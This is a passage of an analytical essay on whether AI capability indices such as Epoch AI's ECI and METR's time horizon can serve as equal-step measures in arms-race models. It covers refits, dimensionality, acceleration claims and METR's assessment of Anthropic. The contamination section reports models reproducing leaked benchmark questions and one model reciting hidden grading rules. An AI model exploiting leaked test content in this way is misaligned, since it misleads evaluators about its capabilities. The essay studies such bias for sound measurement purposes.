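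New benchmarks cause a different problem, because their difficulty is hard to estimate while every AI model scores near zero. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark, and no other model has done better. With a slope of 0.2, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 169. With a slope of 0.08, it would be about 199. Scores near zero contain little information about the slope, so both estimates fit the data. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may then receive too high an ECI, until later results lower the estimated difficulty.

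A capability index also depends on how testers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, Ho and colleagues' method would give it roughly double the weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. As a simplified example, suppose benchmark A alone would put an AI model at 140, benchmark B alone would put it at 150, and the two have equal influence. The combined estimate is 145. After A is split in two, the estimate is (140 + 140 + 150)/3, or about 143.

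This happens in the ECI, which has separate entries for two versions of ARC-AGI, two versions of the computer-use test OSWorld and two parts of FrontierMath. The entries in each pair differ in difficulty, which is a good reason to keep them separate, but doing so still gives related tests more influence. CAISI weights domains equally, so splitting a benchmark can't give its domain more influence, though it would still shift weight within the domain.

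### How refits change the past

Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, so new results can change the ECI of an AI model that nobody has retested. The table of scores also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number of benchmarks as 41 in mid-2026, compared with 59 now. Here are the values of four AI models from late 2025 in successive editions of the data:

| AI model | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Late 2026 |
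|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 154.7 | 155.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 | 153.3 | 155 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | 153.1 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 149.6 | 150.0 | 152 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's score changed by less than half a point between summer and September, a tiny amount compared with the 90% interval Epoch AI published in the summer (152.2 to 161.4). That interval was wide partly because it included uncertainty about the scale itself. Even GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition, had an interval of 147.3 to 156.3. In the current version, the anchors, including GPT-5, have no interval, and the uncertainty of every other AI model is relative to them.

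The standard GPT-5.2 changed more. In December, Epoch AI had it 2 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. From the summer onwards it was slightly ahead, and in the latest profile, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, it is 2 points ahead. With the frontier advancing by 14 points a year, that 4-point swing equals about three and a half months of progress. The December intervals overlapped by more than 5 points, so the original order was uncertain from the start. Even so, a modeller who had recorded which company led at the end of 2025 would have had to change the answer.

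GPT-5.2 was only weeks old in December, so later test results probably account for much of its rise. The latest values may also reflect Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian fit. In September, it still calculated its intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

Revising an anchor model's underlying estimate changes the scores of all non-anchor models. Suppose new results lowered GPT-5's underlying estimate by 5% of the distance between the two anchors. GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but a model at 170 would move to about 172, and every rate of progress in ECI points per year would rise by about 5%.

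A race modeller should therefore take all values from the same edition. In the September data, the rise from GPT-5.2 to Claude Fable 5, released six months later, is 9.2 points. Using the December value for GPT-5.2 and the September value for Claude Fable 5 makes it 10.5 points, or 14% more. Old editions are still useful if rivals respond to what they believe about each other. In that case, the reaction term should contain the value they could see at the time, even if it later turned out to be wrong.

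### One dimension or several

Both indices represent each AI model's capability with one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number is not enough and say they chose it for simplicity. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether AI can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

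Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second combined strength in agentic tasks, such as office work on a computer, with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The AI models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's, hence "Claudiness", but the component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. However, the analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar AI models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

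The large first component has two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a race model because in a contingent world a country could concentrate on one ability, such as military hacking, and get far ahead in it without moving its index much.

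Ho and colleagues reply that the single number predicts scores well. Their predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI also found that different benchmarks rank AI models similarly. Among 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

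But these statistics pool AI models of different ages. Newer ones are better at almost everything, so two skills will be correlated across the table even if they are unrelated among AI models released in the same month. Race models compare AI models from the same period, for which a single number could predict much less. Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single factor.

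A four-axis extension of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, roughly separates abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-dimensional version did. Part of that advantage probably comes from including human test-takers in the data, since most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many AI models show the reverse.

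Only 6% of its table had entries, and the scores alone didn't determine the axes. Repeated runs agreed on one set only after the developers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new releases in a family of AI models tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the AI models differently on the agentic axis. No frontier AI model had taken the tests that best define the question-answering axis, so recent AI models' positions on that axis come largely from the assumptions. The assumption that new releases tend to improve is a particular problem for race modellers because it builds in some of the progress they want to measure.

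### A vector of capabilities in a race equation

With several axes, x and y in Richardson's equations become vectors, or lists of numbers. The equations keep their form,

dx/dt = Ky − Ax + g

dy/dt = Lx − By + h

but K, A, L and B are now matrices, or square tables of coefficients. An entry in K might show how strongly side A's work on coding responds to side B's progress in science. With four axes, each matrix has 16 entries, and g and h have four each, which makes 72 coefficients instead of 6.

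If the vector is the right description, an average of its elements may not be a state variable. Suppose side A has a capability of 160 in coding and 140 in science, and side B responds only to coding, with a coefficient of 0.2 per year. The reaction term is then 32 points a year. If A's strengths are reversed, it is 28. The average is 150 in both cases, so a model that uses only the average predicts the same response. A single number still works if the skills always rise in fixed proportions, or if both sides respond only to one weighted sum of the skills and each side's own restraint depends on that same sum.

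The stability test also changes, because comparing ab with kl is no longer enough. The modeller has to check the eigenvalues of the whole system, and there are eight of them if each side has four axes. A race could stabilise in science while growing without limit in hacking. If each side leads on a different axis, there may be no answer to who is ahead.

With one axis, the modeller can choose only the zero and the unit of the scale, but several axes also allow the axes themselves to be redefined. For example, the modeller can replace coding and science with their sum and difference, and the expected test scores stay the same as long as the benchmarks' weights change to match. This replacement changes the entries of K and the other matrices, so a claim that B reacts to A's coding depends on the choice of axes. The eigenvalues don't change, so the conclusion about stability stays the same.

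Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber offer a compromise, since people choose the subjects in advance and don't have to extract them from the scores. Epoch AI scales each index to match the general ECI, so an AI model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical AI model with a general ECI of 160. A race model that tracked only mathematics and software engineering would still have 20 coefficients to estimate.

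## Whether equal steps on an index are equal amounts of capability

Richardson's equations need a capability scale with equal steps, and Epoch AI intends the ECI to be one. But we can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether its steps are equal, and it isn't obvious what "equal" should mean for capability.

### Equal steps as equal odds

The best case for equal steps comes from one-parameter models like CAISI's, in which a 200-point rise triples the odds of solving any task. Suppose three AI models, P, Q and R, are 200 points apart and attempt tasks at three levels of difficulty (1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 points):

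| AI model | Capability in points | Capability on a stretched scale | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Q | 1,200 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| R | 1,400 | 9 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

On easy tasks, the odds of success go from 1:1 for P to 3:1 for Q and 9:1 for R. On hard tasks, they go from 1:9 to 1:3 to 1:1. Both steps triple the odds at every level of difficulty, so they are equal in a clear sense. This claim is testable, because no one-parameter scale would fit the results if the step from Q to R had tripled the odds on easy tasks but only doubled them on hard ones.

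The ECI supports a weaker version of the claim because each benchmark has its own slope. One ECI point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. On either benchmark, though, the factor is supposed to be the same at an ECI of 100 as at 150.

Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, pointed out in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975) that we can stretch an ability scale however we like, as long as we reshape the curve that turns ability into test results. On the stretched scale in the third column of the table, the AI models' capabilities are 1, 3 and 9, as are the three task difficulties. The chance of success is now capability/(capability + difficulty), so Q's chance on hard tasks is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, as before. All nine percentages are the same on both scales, but the steps between the AI models are now 2 and 6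 instead of 200 and 200.

More testing can't settle which scale is right, because the scales predict the same result on every test. The stretched scale also has a precedent, since the mathematician Georg Rasch used ratios of this kind when he introduced the one-parameter model in 1960.

Each step between P, Q and R does triple the odds, but calling the steps equal amounts of capability is a decision, and it may be a poor one for some purposes. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 99% to about 99.7%. A customer who checks every answer would hardly notice the second improvement, but one who lets the AI run unattended might value it more than the first.

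A logistic curve is not the only one that fits real benchmark data well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did about as well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve for 86.4%. But the two curves imply different distances between scores. Going from 80% to 90% on a test is as large a step as going from 50% to 60% if the line is right, and about twice as large if the logistic curve is right.

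### Distances from order alone

Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to avoid choosing a curve. In *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), they considered two factors that together produce a result, when we know only which results are higher. They proved that if the order of the results meets certain conditions, each factor can be measured on an interval scale. Here the factors are the AI model's capability and the task's difficulty, and the result is the success rate.

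In the table, P does as well on medium tasks as Q does on hard ones (25%), so the improvement from P to Q exactly offsets the increase in difficulty from medium to hard. Q does as well on medium tasks as R does on hard ones (50%), so the improvement from Q to R offsets the same increase, and the two improvements must be equal. This argument uses only matching success rates, so it would still work if we squared every percentage or relabelled them in any other way that kept their order.

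The same reasoning provides a test. P scores the same on medium tasks as Q does on hard ones, so the step in capability from P to Q equals the step in difficulty from medium to hard. Q scores the same on easy tasks as R does on medium ones (75%), so the step from Q to R equals the step from easy to medium. The step from P to R must therefore equal the step from easy to hard, which means P must score the same on easy tasks as R does on hard ones. Both score 50%, so the results pass the test. If R had scored 60% on hard tasks and the other scores were unchanged, no set of capability and difficulty values would reproduce the order of the results by subtraction.

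Luce and Tukey called this condition cancellation. Their proof also needs enough intermediate levels of capability and difficulty to make the trade-offs exact, and enough small steps must add up to any larger one. Testing for cancellation takes a lot of data. A tester would need about 200 tasks at each level of difficulty to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one at two standard errors.

Benchmark averages fail a more basic condition, that tests have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for an AI model with an ECI of 140, but easier for one with an ECI of 150. The ECI's unequal slopes therefore rule out the simple additive structure that Luce and Tukey studied. CAISI's index has that structure only because CAISI assumed it, and nobody seems to have checked whether its task results pass the cancellation test.

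Even if the data passed the test perfectly, the modeller would still have to choose how capability and difficulty combine. On the stretched scale, the same trade-offs hold with division in place of subtraction, so tripling capability offsets tripling difficulty. Luce and Tukey's theorem therefore establishes equal steps only if the modeller has already decided that capability and difficulty combine by subtraction.

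Joel Michell, a psychologist who has long doubted that mental tests measure quantities, raised another objection in *Conjoint Measurement and the Rasch Paradox* (2008). If luck played no part in testing, each AI model would solve every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The results would then show the order of the models and tasks but not the distances between them. In the one-parameter (Rasch) model, all information about distance comes from the unpredictability of the results. This is odd because we would expect removing luck to make a measurement more precise.

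For a benchmark average, the size of a step depends partly on which tasks the designers included. Suppose models P, Q and R solve 40, 50 and 60 of 100 tasks, with no luck involved. If the designers had added ten tasks that only R could solve, the counts would be 40, 50 and 70, and the second step would look twice as large as the first. The ECI reduces this problem by pooling dozens of benchmarks, but can't remove it if most designers aim their tasks at the same range of difficulty.

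### Human working time

One way to give the steps meaning is to tie the index to something that already has a unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses working time. It gives models mostly software tasks and measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted their capability scale, C, to METR's results and got

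time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. GPT-5, at C = 2.65, comes out at about three hours. They fitted the formula to roughly 60% of the AI models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The median for individual benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten AI models.

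Since 20 ECI points equal 0.84 units of C in the 2025 estimates, each ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, and the horizon doubles every 4.5 points. This gives a step on the index a practical meaning. If the relationship holds across the scale, the steps from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 each make the horizon about 4.7 times as long.

Recent results are roughly consistent with the formula but barely test it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimates as about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. The formula gives 3.0 and 6.5 hours from the models' ECI values. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to about 16 ECI points, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the same model's ECI is about three points wide. The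 time horizon is easier to understand than the ECI but is now much less precise at the frontier.

METR's measure was saturating too. Globaia's summary of METR's results lists the longest time horizon in April 2026 as roughly 17 hours and notes that METR considered measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Under the formula, 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of about 161, and GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 would correspond to 36 hours.

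The analyst's choices matter more once models can complete most of the tasks in a set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent AI models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, so it lowered the measured rate of progress as well as the level. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with a revised set. Over a year, horizons would grow tenfold at the first rate and seventeenfold at the second.

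METR extended the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results count against a central assumption of the time anchor, that tasks taking people equally long are about equally hard for AI.

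A race modeller must also choose between hours and their logarithm. A rise from 1 to 2 hours is the same step on the ECI as a rise from 8 to 16, but the second is eight times as large in hours. If a government responds to the hours of work that its rival's AI can take over, Richardson's reaction term should use hours. The ECI would then be the wrong scale even if the formula were perfect.

### Training compute

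Computing power is another candidate, because developers know what a tenfold increase in it means. Within a family of AI models built with the same methods and data, Ho and colleagues expect

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b reflects the quality of the methods. If this is right, every equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

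The factor is hard to estimate precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The last column of the table below shows how much more compute would be needed, with unchanged methods, to cover the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| Family | k | ECI points from ten times the compute | Compute multiple for 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
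| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9.9 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 67 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 1,097 |

The uncertainty also affects estimates of how quickly methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year on average, but the estimates for the three families range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

The low value of k belongs to the most capable family. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the LLaMA 3.1 models score between 115 and 129 on the ECI, and the original LLaMA models between 96 and 110. Gaining one point might therefore take more compute higher up the scale, in which case equal ECI steps are not equal in compute. Or the newer family's training methods may differ in some way that affects the slope. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

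They also estimated k from all the AI models whose training compute they could estimate, and got 0.22. That is probably too high, because newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, so some of the improvement from methods is counted as an effect of compute. The straight-line relationship is also an assumption. If better methods help more at larger scales, they change k instead of b, and the compute value of an ECI point changes from year to year.

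### Written levels, human populations and prices

Other anchors don't depend on time or hardware. The ADELE project, for example, rates each test question from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities, using written descriptions of what each level demands. An AI model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Because the descriptions define the levels, a question's level doesn't change when new AI models take the test. But the descriptions show only that level 4 is harder than level 3. Treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 3 assumes that the descriptions space the levels evenly.

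IQ tests take their unit from the spread of human scores. Test makers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15, and usually adjust the scores to follow a bell curve. Steps of 15 points are then equal by construction, although going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about 34% of people and going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. An AI index built this way would have no human scores to anchor it above about 195, where the most able of eight billion people would be.

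The result also depends on the tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that no single index can order tests both by how difficult they are for people and by how difficult they are for many AI models. A human scale for AI therefore requires deciding which human abilities count.

A modeller could measure capability by what customers will pay for it. Suppose they will pay $1 for a task done by an AI model that scores 140 on an index, $2 at 150 and $4 at 160. Each ten points would then double what they will pay, and the modeller could use the logarithm of that amount as the capability scale. But the amount also depends on what customers need and what else they can buy. When a good substitute appears, they will pay less for an AI model that hasn't changed. Observed prices also depend on running costs, since developers can cut prices when those costs fall.

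### Acceleration as a test case

Claims that AI progress is speeding up depend the most on the assumption that equal steps on an index are equal amounts of capability. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning trend starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024.

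The two trends cover different parts of the scale. The fitted line for non-reasoning models ends at 135.5, and the one for reasoning models starts at 137.3. If we made every step below 137 about 2.3 times as large, both groups would improve by 14 points a year, GPT-4 would move from 126 to 112, and every AI model would keep its rank. For any single series that always rises, we could also label each level with the date on which the frontier reached it, and progress on that scale would always be exactly one year per year.

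When o1-mini came out, it had an ECI of 136.6, and no non-reasoning model in the data reached that level until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. This lead depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same under any rescaling that preserves their order. The lead is uncertain, however, because the 90% intervals for the two models overlap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves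 did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That could be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Another possible reason is that the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers train AI models intensively.

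The ECI and METR's time horizon both show the acceleration, which is some evidence that it isn't a peculiarity of one scale. However, the two measures cover many of the same AI models, both focus on tasks with checkable answers, and both are estimated by fitting logistic curves. Epoch AI also chose the logarithm of the horizon because it made past progress roughly linear, whereas a horizon that doubles every seven months is already accelerating when measured in hours.

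### How well the method detects a speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true capabilities. Capability rose at a steady 0.55 units a year, and in some runs it rose faster from the start of 2027. Each simulated AI model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and its capability included random noise. The method then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

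The method detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every AI model sped up. It took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

In simulations without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. If a real doubling happened in one period out of five and the method always detected it, only about 40% of its detections would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag accelerations for further investigation, which seems right given these numbers.

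The experiment shows how well the method recovers a change in speed if the scale is already right. It can't show whether the steps are equal, because the simulated capabilities were on an equal-step scale from the start.

On the historical data, the method found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase just short of the twofold threshold. Including older AI models reduced the increase to about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI later estimated a similar 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in the time horizon, in October 2024. A break in April would precede the first reasoning model by five months, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already changed.

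### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most prominent acceleration claim of 2026 is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

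The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

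Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including AI models Anthropic hasn't released raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In Epoch AI's public ECI data, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio of these rates is 1.7, similar to the lower estimate, but it falls to 1.3 if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5.

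All these ratios are valid only if equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability. The table shows how small the later steps would have to be in capability, relative to the earlier ones, for each acceleration to disappear.

| Comparison | Reported ratio of speeds | Relative size of later steps at which it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, reasoning and non-reasoning models | 2.3 | 43% |
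| Ho and colleagues, after and before April 2024 | 1.95 | 51% |
| AECI, after and before October 2025 | 1.9 | 53% |
| AECI, with all developers | 1.4 | 71% |
| AECI, lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 91% |

The external anchors give little reason to think that later steps are so much smaller. If anything, the LLaMA estimates suggest that points higher up the scale take more compute. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, METR's measured time horizon grew slightly more than the formula predicted. By either anchor, the ECI might understate the acceleration. But the compute evidence comes from well below the current frontier, and the time horizon of Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to rule out that the ECI overstates it.

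*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also judged that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The 80% figure is a share of the acceleration, so it also depends on how we measure speed. METR's overall judgement may rest on stronger evidence than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much the judgement depends on the index.

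The scale matters for policy because Anthropic has a safety threshold based on how much AI has sped up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If that indicator has the same weakness as the ECI, the ratio would reach 2 if its recent steps represented just 1.5% more capability than its earlier ones, and nobody can check the spacing of a capability index that finely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had already crossed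 its early-warning threshold with the AI models it had in July.

Evaluators could check part of the claim using order alone. Suppose Anthropic and its competitors were level and improving at the same speed, and then only Anthropic doubled its speed. After a year, its best AI model would be at a level that the others would need another year to reach, and that lead would be the same on any scale. However, the check would miss an acceleration that all developers shared, and evaluators would have to wait for the competitors to catch up before they could measure the lead.

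## Contamination and other errors that differ between rivals

A benchmark score can be wrong even if its scale is perfect. For example, the questions may have been in an AI model's training data, or a tester may have given the model poor tools. In a race model, the size of such errors often matters less than whether they affect both sides equally.

Suppose A's true capability is x and the measurement adds a bias of u, while B's true capability is y and its bias is v. The measured values are

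X = x + u

Y = y + v

and the measured gap is X − Y = (x − y) + (u − v). Two biases of 5 points cancel out. If A's bias is 1 and B's is 5, a trailing B seems 4 points closer than it is. And if B's bias grows by 2 points a year, B seems to improve by 2 points a year even while standing still.

Putting the measured values into Richardson's first equation gives

dX/dt = kY − aX + g + (au − kv) + du/dt

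Constant biases shift the zero point of each side's scale, so they change only the fitted grievance terms. In the mild race, overstating both sides by 5 units raises both grievance terms from 2 to 3. Overstating only B by 5 lowers A's term to 1 and raises B's to 4, so B appears to have four times as much reason to arm as A, even though the two are identical. If the biases drift, no constant g fits, and part of the error is likely to distort the estimates of k and a.

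Even a shared error can distort the gap between two AI models, because memorised answers raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Suppose two models would score 90% and 50% on a fair test, but both have memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. They score 92% and 60%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 32.

### Leaked questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in an AI model's training data. The direct check is to search the data for them. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most AI models have no public figures on this overlap. Outsiders without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

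One way to detect contamination is to reword the test questions. An AI model that has memorised the test, rather than learned the skill, should do worse on the new wording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried this on models deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for any change in difficulty, these models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions, but a comparison with newly written questions detected them.

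They then compared 47 public AI models on four benchmarks. Rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997, and no AI model moved more than three places. The extra advantage on the original wording was below 3.5 points in 95% of cases. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on the mathematics test GSM8K. In simulations, leaks had to favour half the AI models by about 16 points before they noticeably changed the ranking.

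This is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for race models. A ranking of 47 AI models can stay almost the same when one of them has a large bias, whereas a race model may use only the best AI model from each country. The 47 AI models were also from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Because the baseline was Llama 2, the method can't detect contamination that Llama 2 shared.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents more recent and more direct evidence from four Chinese base models, which continue a text and haven't yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval, including a typo in one solution, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base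 reproduced 9%.

To correct for this, the paper counts every reproduced question as wrong. Average scores on 20 benchmarks then fall by 1.3 points for Tencent's base model, 1.5 for DeepSeek's, 5.0 for Xiaomi's and 16.6 for Baidu's, which drops from first place to last.

That correction is probably too harsh, because an AI model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures for Baidu's model also show how it did on the questions it didn't reproduce:

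| Benchmark | Share of questions reproduced | Original score | Score with no credit for those | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86.5% |

If the remaining questions were new to the model, leaks added less than 5 points on each of these tests. But the model may have memorised those questions too without writing them out, and only six HumanEval problems are left. New questions would be a much better check than either correction.

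Contamination can also change from one release to the next. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the Chinese model had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. A month later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, whose grading rules are partly hidden from the model being tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a chorale, K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task never mentioned them.

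Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably learned the rules it recalled during the later training. Some of its measured improvement since July may therefore come from increased bias in its score, but nobody has shown how many points the recalled rules added.

### Training for the type of test

Developers can also raise scores without using any test questions, by training on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. They compared 56 base models using the equation

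score = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for AI models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they gave this training to only some of the older models, which created a similar advantage. Training all of the older models removed that advantage.

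Leaked questions don't seem to explain the result. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer AI models had no clear advantage until the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

This is a drifting bias, in the sense used above. Newer AI models would seem to get more out of the same compute, when they had mainly had more practice at the kind of task being tested. But practice produces real skill, so whether the higher scores are biased depends on what the modeller wants x to represent. If x represents capabilities that could frighten a rival government, for example, it might include skill at finding software vulnerabilities but probably not skill at multiple-choice questions.

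Giving each model the same extra training is expensive, and outsiders can't easily do it with models whose weights are secret. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a cheaper check, which compares benchmarks with each other to look for scores that become inflated after a benchmark is released.

Testers can also switch to a new test. In 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that leading AI models were within 30 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro but spread over 70 points on the new DeepSWE. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero, which VentureBeat took as a sign of inflated scores on older tests. If so, Chinese models aren't the only ones with inflated scores. But a harder test could produce both the wider spread and Haiku's drop even if no scores were inflated.

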